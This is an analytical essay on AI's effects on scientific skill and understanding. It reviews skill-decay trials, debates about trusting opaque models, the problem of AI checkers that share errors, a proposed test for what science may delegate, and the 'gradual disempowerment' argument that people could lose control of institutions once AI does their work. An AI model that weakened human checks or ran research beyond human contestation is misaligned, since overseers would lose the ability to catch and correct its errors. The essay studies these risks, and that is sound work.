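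A case that did not involve AI gives better evidence that trained people forget. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues looked at accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When the accountants no longer had it, they could not remember how to do several routine tasks. They had gone much longer without practice than the Polish doctors, so it is more plausible that they had lost the ability itself.

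### Programmers learning a new library

Beginners have no skill to forget, so researchers have to test whether they acquire one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial for Anthropic with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used the programming language Python at least weekly for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that handle several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, as they knew they would.

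According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the group with AI scored an average of 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the group without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, and the difference could easily have been chance. The group without AI made more mistakes during the task, and the researchers think that fixing those mistakes taught them to find errors.

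The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked the AI a question or two, then let it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on the AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
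| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged 69 per cent, about the same as those who had no AI. The other 12 averaged 33 per cent. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so the scores don't show that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 per cent comes from two people.

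Anthropic sells AI programming tools, so it had little commercial reason to want this result, though it had more reason to recommend the "learning modes" in such products. The main limitation is that the engineers took the quiz right after the task. Those who scored badly might still have learned Trio well over the following month, as they used it again at work.

### When AI helps people learn

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether AI helps or harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants in total. In these trials, AI improved people's immediate performance but made them perform worse when they later worked alone. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In another experiment, with 117 participants, ChatGPT improved people's essays but had no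 detectable effect on how much they learned.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students who studied with AI improved more on a test they took without it. After one study session, students without AI had raised their scores by about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Students with AI had gained about a quarter more, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. They were more likely to break the rules during the first test, so some of their advantage may not have been learning. Still, the result counts against any general claim that people who study with AI learn less.

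The design of the assistant may explain part of the disagreement. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) describes a version of an AI tool that reduced the harm to students' learning by giving them hints instead of answers. A teacher can choose such a tool for a class, but a junior researcher with a deadline will usually have a tool that supplies answers and a good reason to ask for them.

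### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

Scientists increasingly supervise programs that write code for them, so it matters whether reading the code is enough to understand it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their files directly, showed them each change and explained what it had done. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

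The students with the agent finished more of the task in less time, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. Reviewing the agent's changes evidently taught them less than writing the code themselves would have. Those who pasted the instructions straight into the agent, or accepted its edits automatically, tended to understand least. Students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use.

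Half of these questions were a poor test of supervision because they asked students to remember what was in their code, and a supervisor can open the file. Students who used the agent also did worse when asked what a piece of code was for, but the result was less clear when they were asked how the page would behave if the code changed. Answering that last kind of question is probably closest to what a person does when looking for a mistake.

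In a more practical test, the students had to add features to their pages without the agent, including a reset button and another way to win. Students who had used the agent earlier did slightly better, mostly because they started with more complete pages. Among students whose first pages were equally good, those who had written their own code did better.

### Skills that people need for checking

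Such experiments only loosely support the conclusion, sometimes drawn from them, that losing a task matters less than losing a judgement. The accountants lost routine tasks, and the programmers with AI did worst at finding errors, but none of the studies compared the two kinds of skill in the same people. It also matters whether people need the skill they have handed over to the machine to check its work.

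Checking a calculator's answer usually doesn't take the skill the calculator replaced, since someone who has forgotten long division can still multiply the answer back. In colonoscopy, a laboratory can confirm that a growth the doctor removed was an adenoma, but the only way to find one the doctor missed is for somebody to look again, which takes the skill that may have declined.

In research, checking delegated work sometimes requires the skill that was delegated and sometimes doesn't. A mathematician who can no longer prove a theorem unaided can still run a proof checker. But a chemist who wants to know whether an agent has overlooked a more promising reaction has to think about which reactions are promising, which is the work she gave to the agent. The meteorologists described the same difficulty when they worried that forecasters would stop recognising the rare days when a forecast needs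 a large correction.

The programming studies apply fairly directly to science, because many scientists write code to analyse their data and learn to do it on the job. The colonoscopy results apply best to work such as inspecting telescope images, where a trained person makes the same kind of visual judgement hundreds of times. They are much weaker evidence about choosing research questions. A doctor's detection rate can show a decline in skill within three months, but a scientist may choose only a few major projects in a decade, and no one scores those choices, so it could take many years for anyone to notice if scientists were getting worse at making them.

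### When a profession stops teaching

An experiment lasting an hour, or even a year, cannot show that a profession has stopped passing on a skill. The clearest precedent is printed logarithm tables, which schools largely stopped teaching after pocket calculators arrived. Science did not suffer much, because scientists could still check a calculator's answers. Rinta-Kahila expects a more serious loss in programming, accounting and law, as AI takes over the basic work people used to do early in their careers. Lenharo quotes his warning that the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well. This is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured such a loss.

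It could also be hard to foresee. Among Balepur's students who wrote their own code, those who started out knowing more about web programming produced better pages. Among those with the agent, prior knowledge made little difference to the quality of the page but still strongly predicted who understood it. A supervisor who saw only the finished pages could not have told which students were learning.

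Tests without AI can help to distinguish people who use AI alongside practice from those who use it as a substitute. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users linked to teams at two major contests. This is probably because such contests select people who use AI alongside practice rather than in place of it, although the records cannot prove this. A university could test its doctoral students in a similar way by asking them to find the fault in an analysis without an AI assistant. It would first need to decide which skills its scientists must have, and to keep enough people who could mark the test.

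## Is dependence on AI a new kind of dependence? The arguments

A university that wants its scientists to keep certain skills has to say what those skills are for. Scientists can give up many skills, as they did with fast mental arithmetic, if they may rely on any machine that has proved accurate, but far fewer if someone has to understand how each result came about. Much of the general debate about AI in science is about which of these standards is right, and philosophers had begun a version of it before AI was involved.

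### The earlier dispute about simulation

By the 2000s, some philosophers were saying that computer simulation called for a new philosophy of science. Frigg and Reiss (2009), in *The philosophy of simulation*, thought these claims were overblown and concluded that simulations raise "few if any new philosophical problems". Most of the problems they found were variants of ones philosophers had already discussed in other contexts.

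Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, answered them in the same issue of *Synthese*. He argued in part that a simulation can have what he called essential opacity, which no amount of study would remove. A student who doesn't understand a telescope can learn optics, but a large simulation has too many steps for any person or team to follow.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, explains why Frigg and Reiss still have a good answer. People choose the equations in a simulation, have independent reasons to believe them, and know why the method of solving them works. For example, a program that simulates planets orbiting a star moves them forward in short time steps. With the simplest method, halving the step roughly halves the error, so an astronomer can run the simulation with both step sizes and estimate the error without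 inspecting a billion steps.

A trained neural network lacks this support. Duede points out that people can read all its numbers and see how it combines them, but they don't know what principle, if any, the numbers encode, or where that principle stops applying. Frigg and Reiss's defence of simulation therefore doesn't extend to a system like AlphaFold.

Opacity alone still doesn't distinguish AI. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) defines opacity practically, by whether the person responsible could follow the steps from input to output in time to act, and how much effort that would take. By that definition, people are often opaque to each other and even to themselves. An experienced pathologist, for example, may be unable to say what made her suspect that a cell was cancerous.

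### Trust and reliance

Unlike a neural network, the pathologist can answer for her mistakes. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, thinks this difference is crucial. She starts from the view, widely accepted among philosophers who study scientific collaboration, that scientists have to trust their colleagues because they cannot recheck everything their colleagues do. Trust in this sense is more than reliance, since a colleague who invents data betrays the people who trusted her, whereas a broken thermometer only disappoints its users. Peer review and good records reduce the need for trust but never remove it, because somebody has to trust the reviewers and the record-keepers.

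On this view, relying on an instrument means trusting the people behind it, not the instrument itself. Someone crossing a bridge, for example, trusts its engineers and builders. Similarly, a biologist can use a microscope she doesn't understand, as long as somebody trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that for many AI systems no such person exists, because the developers can't understand how they work either. One of her examples is a small, colourful patch that researchers designed to confuse programs that identify objects in photographs. When the patch was in the picture, the programs identified a toaster, whatever else was there, and it is not entirely clear why.

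She is also concerned about choices that involve values. A program that looks for tumours in tissue samples has to trade missed tumours against false alarms. If a person made that trade-off, colleagues could ask them to justify it. With a neural network, the trade-off may be set during training without anyone having knowingly chosen it.

Koskinen considers whether a scientist and an AI system could count as one combined agent, with the scientist answering for both, and finds that none of three accounts supports this. The philosopher Ronald Giere held that the Hubble telescope and its staff produce knowledge together, but that only people can deserve praise or blame. Palermos and Pritchard allow combined agents only if the human member can monitor how the instrument is working, which the opacity of AI prevents. Andy Clark drops that requirement, but then nobody can properly answer for what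 the machine does.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. Nobody understands everything its network learned in training, yet biologists have good reason to rely on it. He concludes that they don't need to trust someone who understands the system, but they do need tests that have convincingly established its reliability for their use, and they need to be able to trust the researchers who ran those tests. The independent assessors at CASP are one example of such researchers.

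Durán and Formanek had taken a similar position on simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), arguing that scientists may rely on an opaque program if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. Scientists can show this by checking the program and comparing its results with reality, testing whether a result holds when the assumptions change, looking at the program's past successes and failures, and drawing on expert knowledge. Koskinen accepts that this describes scientists' practice well, but objects that it leaves out responsibility. Ortmann's version is less open to that objection, because he moves trust from the people who built a system to the people who tested it.

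Zakharova goes further, arguing that AlphaFold's predictions already function as scientific knowledge, even though the principles behind them are opaque to people. On this account, the scientific community can know something that no individual knows. Hardwig had also suggested that the community might be the knower, but the physicists in his example collectively held all the evidence.

Koskinen's standard may be too strict. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replied that purely human science is never free of uncertainty either, so it may be too much to demand full transparency from AI before trusting its output. People can also be responsible for things they don't fully understand. A drug company is responsible for a drug's side effects even if nobody knows how the drug works, and an AI company could hardly escape blame by saying its product was too complicated.

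Ortmann's requirement that someone has tested the system in the relevant context is hard to meet where scientists don't know the right answers. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) points out that scientific AI works at the edge of human knowledge, and that errors are most likely to go unnoticed where people know least. By contrast, early AI images often showed hands with six fingers, which were easy to spot because everyone knows what a hand looks like. Biologists can keep testing AlphaFold because laboratories keep working out new protein structures. Nobody has a comparable set of right answers for a system that recommends research questions, so by Ortmann's standard scientists don't yet have good grounds to rely on one.

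### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede accepts that scientists can have good reasons to rely on neural networks, but he thinks these differ from their reasons for relying on instruments or experts. He rejects the simplest reason, a good track record. Developers test a network on examples left out of its training data, but two networks with equal scores can behave very differently when conditions change. Rare events are more common in many kinds of real data than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test can leave out many of them.

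Scientists can trust an instrument such as a Geiger counter because of how it physically works, as well as its track record. Radiation entering its gas-filled tube knocks an electron loose, and if the voltage is high enough, the electric field necessarily makes that electron free others until there is enough charge to measure. No such physical chain connects a protein to AlphaFold's prediction. The network is a mathematical function whose output a person could in principle calculate by hand.

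Relying on an expert is different again. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and others reviewed the proof. Duede thinks this is reasonable because the proof exists and somebody can examine it. It is doubtful whether a neural network has reasons for its output, and if it does, nobody can examine them. Researchers have tools that estimate how the output would change if the input were slightly different, but scientists don't usually assess a colleague's argument by working out how she would have answered a different question.

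Duede concludes that AI needs a new kind of justification, perhaps one that comes from experiments on the networks themselves. Critics of the argument from precedent need to show both that dependence on AI is new and that it is unsafe. Duede's conclusion supports the first claim but gives little support to the second.

Ross (2022) defends the comparison with experts in *AI and the expert*. Patients can't examine their doctors' reasons either, Ross argues, and the division of labour between experts and laypeople has worked well enough to be a model for using some opaque AI. Duede could answer that another doctor can examine those reasons on the patient's behalf. The category of instrument may also be more flexible than Duede allows, since Žliobaitė extends it to devices that learned from examples. To that extent the dispute is about words, and a laboratory deciding whether to use a network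 learns more from finding out where the network fails than from settling what to call it.

Duede was writing in 2022, mainly about networks that predict and classify. Today's language models can also produce an argument for people to examine. Duede accepts that opacity does not matter when people can verify the output independently, as they can with a mathematical proof. It matters more when a chemist asks a model why she should study a particular reaction. She can assess the reasons the model gives, but they may have little to do with how it arrived at the suggestion.

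### Illusions of understanding

All these arguments are about when scientists may believe a machine. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, are more concerned with what scientists come to believe about themselves. Messeri is an anthropologist, and Crockett is a psychologist who uses machine learning in her own research. They found that scientists imagined AI in four roles:

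- An Oracle reads the scientific literature, summarises it and suggests hypotheses.
- A Surrogate supplies data, for example by answering a psychologist's questions in place of human volunteers.
- A Quant analyses datasets that are too large or complex for people.
- An Arbiter reviews papers or predicts which findings other laboratories will be able to repeat.

Each role creates demand for the others. Surrogates produce more data for Quants to analyse, which leads to more papers for Arbiters to judge and Oracles to read.

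Messeri and Crockett warn that scientists who trust these systems may "produce more but understand less" without noticing. People who can look something up with a search engine tend to overestimate their own knowledge, and scientists with an Oracle may do the same. A psychologist whose Surrogates answer questionnaires may think that questionnaires cover everything worth asking. She may also assume that the Surrogates have no point of view, when they reflect their training data and the people who built them. More reliable software would not remove these illusions and might strengthen them.

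None of these illusions is unique to AI, as the evidence about search engines shows, and scientists have always been drawn to questions that their instruments could answer. Messeri and Crockett's best answer is that research is unusually likely to encourage trust in AI. In experiments, people trusted it more for tasks that were described as objective or that needed careful analysis, and when they had a heavy workload. Scientists may also treat a system that converses like a colleague as if it were one, which they are unlikely to do with a spectrometer. This makes the illusions a more serious problem than they were with earlier tools, but the difference is one of degree.

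### When two checkers share their mistakes

Messeri and Crockett compare science that relies on a few AI systems to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Crockett says that when many fields build on the same model, an error in it can have widespread effects. Shared errors also make a second check, the most common safeguard, less reliable.

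Suppose, using invented numbers, two AI systems check the same work and each misses 5 per cent of the errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Out of 10,000 errors, both would miss about 25.

If the systems learned from similar data, they will tend to miss the same errors. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two systems always miss the same ones. When each system misses a share *p* of errors, the chance that both miss one is:

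*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both systems miss an error is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.6 per cent. Roughly 260 errors then get past both systems, about ten times as many as before, although each system still misses only 5 per cent of errors. When one system misses an error, the chance that the other also misses it rises from 5 per cent to 52.5 per cent.

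A much less accurate person could be a better second checker. If she misses 20 per cent of errors, but independently of the AI, only 1 per cent get past both (0.05 × 0.2). Even if she missed half of all errors, 2.5 per cent would get past both, slightly fewer than with the second AI system. So showing that AI is more accurate than people does not show that human judgement is redundant. The meteorologists avoided this mistake by testing whether a forecaster improved the forecast, which is a different question from whether she could beat the model when working alone.

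She adds this much only if her misses are independent of the AI's. If she sees the AI's verdict first, she may stop looking. People who trained together or use the same methods can also share mistakes, as the bacteriologists did when they all saw mesosomes. Correlated errors are an old problem, but they could become much more widespread if thousands of laboratories use the same few models both to do their work and to check it. Scientists would need to measure the correlation, but they can do so only on errors they already know about.

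### Heidari and Mohseni's test

In October 2026 Heidari and Mohseni tried to work out what scientists may delegate to AI, without basing their argument on any defect in AI. They assume that AI does the core work of science faster, more accurately and with less bias than people. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They write that people should use its answers, but that in a world that relied on it, nobody could explain why a vaccine worked or carry on if the oracle disappeared.

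Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is human understanding, which a community shares and passes on to new members. It includes being able to explain and challenge a claim, and keeping the skills to work without a particular AI system. They value understanding for its own sake, but also because people need it to notice and correct failures, and because a society can't govern itself if it can't contest what it relies on. They can therefore agree with Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge and still hold that science also needs understanding. To that extent, the disagreement is about the aims of science, and no test of an AI system's accuracy could settle it.

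Two of the objections Heidari and Mohseni consider come directly from the argument from precedent. One is that scientists have always relied on understanding they lack themselves, so dependence is normal. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in the past another person had that understanding, and colleagues could question her and hold her to account.

The other objection is that science loses understanding all the time. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers do by hand the calculations their statistical software does for them. If science survived those losses, it may survive this one. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people stopped doing a task, the understanding it required usually passed to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers. They add that earlier tools automated particular steps and left people to judge the results. AI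 can perform the whole cycle of research, including the criticism that people would otherwise use to find its errors.

They propose a test with two parts:

1. Scientists may delegate a task to AI only if their community can still independently understand, defend and contest the results, and will keep the skills to do so.
2. Accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. The public and its institutions have authority over the goals and uses of research, and researchers have authority over how to do it.

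Scientists reviewing a large, orderly literature could let AI find and screen the papers, because most of the understanding comes from putting the findings together. An anthropologist could not send an AI system to live with the community she studies, because her method is her relationship with the people there. The chemists at Molecule.one, who let a system choose a research direction, would pass the second part only if one of them could give reasons for the choice and had real power to reject it.

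Heidari disclosed that the wording of the test came from Claude's suggestions, which she adopted with minor changes. This is consistent with the test as long as she and Mohseni can defend the wording themselves.

They also want scientific papers to label results that AI has found. A result is verified if people have confirmed it by methods that their community accepts, such as replication or formal proof checking. A result is understood if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. In November 2026 the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was verified but not understood. The psychiatric drug lithium has the same status, because trials show that it works but nobody fully knows why.

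The four-colour theorem is harder to label. Mathematicians can explain and defend the proof, so it seems to count as understood, yet Robin Thomas did not think people fully understood the result. Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding comes in degrees, but a two-value label can't show this.

The labels come with rules. Anyone whose argument relies on a finding nobody understands should say so. Funders should pay people to explain such findings, starting with the findings that would do the most damage if they failed or that many other results depend on. In an emergency, when faster research could save many lives, the public or its representatives could openly suspend the first part of the test, but people would still have to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

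### Did toolmakers always understand their tools?

Heidari and Mohseni's claim that understanding usually passed to someone else has many exceptions. Galileo's telescope is one, and Duede gives others. For a long time, scientists trusted mercury thermometers only because they had observed that mercury expands steadily as it warms, and alchemists tested for acids with litmus long before anyone knew about pH. Heidari and Mohseni themselves mention general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without a complete explanation of how it works.

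Heidari and Mohseni could answer that nobody lost understanding in these cases, because nobody had it before. They are concerned about understanding that people have now and may lose. The defence is reasonable, but it changes which uses of AI should worry them. Before AlphaFold, nobody could reliably work out a protein's shape from its sequence alone, so AlphaFold displaced relatively little understanding even though it is very opaque. An assistant that writes a graduate student's code displaces more, although she can read every line.

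Skills also disappeared before AI without passing to anyone nearby. For example, the accountants who used an automated system for years forgot how to do routine tasks. Accountants elsewhere presumably still knew how, which is Heidari and Mohseni's point, but that was little help to their company.

The claim that earlier tools left people to judge the results is also only partly true. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider don't judge the trigger's individual choices, but they can check its rules and a sample of what it rejects. If an AI agent chose a question, ran the experiments and reviewed its own paper, people would have no rule to inspect and perhaps no sample of what it had passed over. That would be a new kind of dependence, but whether it arises depends on how people use the agent, and the scientists in OpenAI's study usually brought their own question or idea.

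### Could anyone enforce the test?

Heidari and Mohseni concede that nobody can see whether a scientist chose a hypothesis herself or took the one an AI system ranked first. They therefore want institutions to examine people instead of policing their use of AI. Doctoral examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers can show whether someone can explain her work without help. They also want a named person to answer for every research question and conclusion.

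This would catch a student who can't explain her own analysis. It would do less to ensure that humans choose the questions, because a scientist can let an AI system choose and then easily learn good reasons for the choice from the same system. Institutions can enforce that somebody takes responsibility for a decision, but not that she made it herself.

Even the responsible person may become less careful. *Recalibrating academic expertise in the age of generative AI* reports that professionals who use AI writing assistants examine the output closely at first, then gradually accept it with less thought. A label such as "understood" can also lose its value. Lee (2026) warns in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* that scientists have a history of taking signs of credibility out of context and using them for purposes they don't suit. If journals began to favour papers with this label, authors would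 have a reason to apply it too freely. Heidari and Mohseni think that colleagues could expose a false claim by asking questions, but this would require someone to take the time to ask them.

Scientists may not want the test at all. *Scientific slop* notes that no ethics panel asked whether predicting protein structures should remain a human task before AlphaFold spread worldwide. Researchers have cited it nearly 50,000 times, and its developers won a Nobel Prize. Researchers cared about the result, not who or what had produced it. When Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, however, they objected that they could not reproduce its results, and the company released the code. So scientists can pressure even a large company when they care enough about a condition. They have not yet shown that they care as much about understanding as about reproducibility.

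Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that scientific norms do not bind AI companies as they bind universities. A company can publish results faster than anyone can study them, and its employees don't need a doctoral committee's approval. Funders have more influence, since they can ask applicants how they plan to use AI and maintain their understanding of the work. This would cover research that depends on grants, but not research that companies fund themselves.

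### When institutions no longer need people

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for continuity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They group AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal despite their importance. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations need time to rearrange their work around a new technology. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that people will spend more of their working time directing and monitoring AI, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to operating machines.

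If they are right, scientists have time to work out rules for using AI, as they did for computer-assisted proofs. But Bainbridge thought automation makes monitoring harder. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this kind of worry by pointing to other forms of control, such as audits and limits on what a system may do. These controls suit an agent with a narrow job better than one that chooses its own research topics.

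In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if every AI system worked as intended and change came slowly. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. People can put pressure on an institution that needs them by refusing to cooperate. If AI does the work instead, the institution has less reason to respond to that pressure. Elections and laws may remain, but people have less power to make institutions abide by them. Competition also pushes each organisation to replace people, because one that doesn't falls behind.

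Heidari and Mohseni draw on this argument, which is easy to apply to research. Governments pay for universities partly because they need trained scientists. A scientist who thinks a project is dangerous can refuse to work on it, and if enough of her colleagues agree, the project stops. A laboratory run by AI agents could continue the project without these scientists. This is a forecast about institutions, and nobody has shown it happening in science.

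One reply is that people often keep their influence after institutions stop needing their work. Retired people do little work, but they vote, and governments in many countries protect their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensions arose in economies that needed workers, who expected to grow old themselves, and that a society that no longer needed workers might treat pensioners differently.

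Heidari and Mohseni suggest another way for people to remain necessary. Even if an AI system could predict an election result with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from people having voted. They think the same is true of decisions about which questions science should pursue. A law could require public funders to put these decisions to a panel of scientists and members of the public. Funders would then need those people no matter how well an AI system could choose the questions. A later government could repeal the law, so it would be safer to pass it while funders still depend on scientists to do the research and scientists can still refuse.
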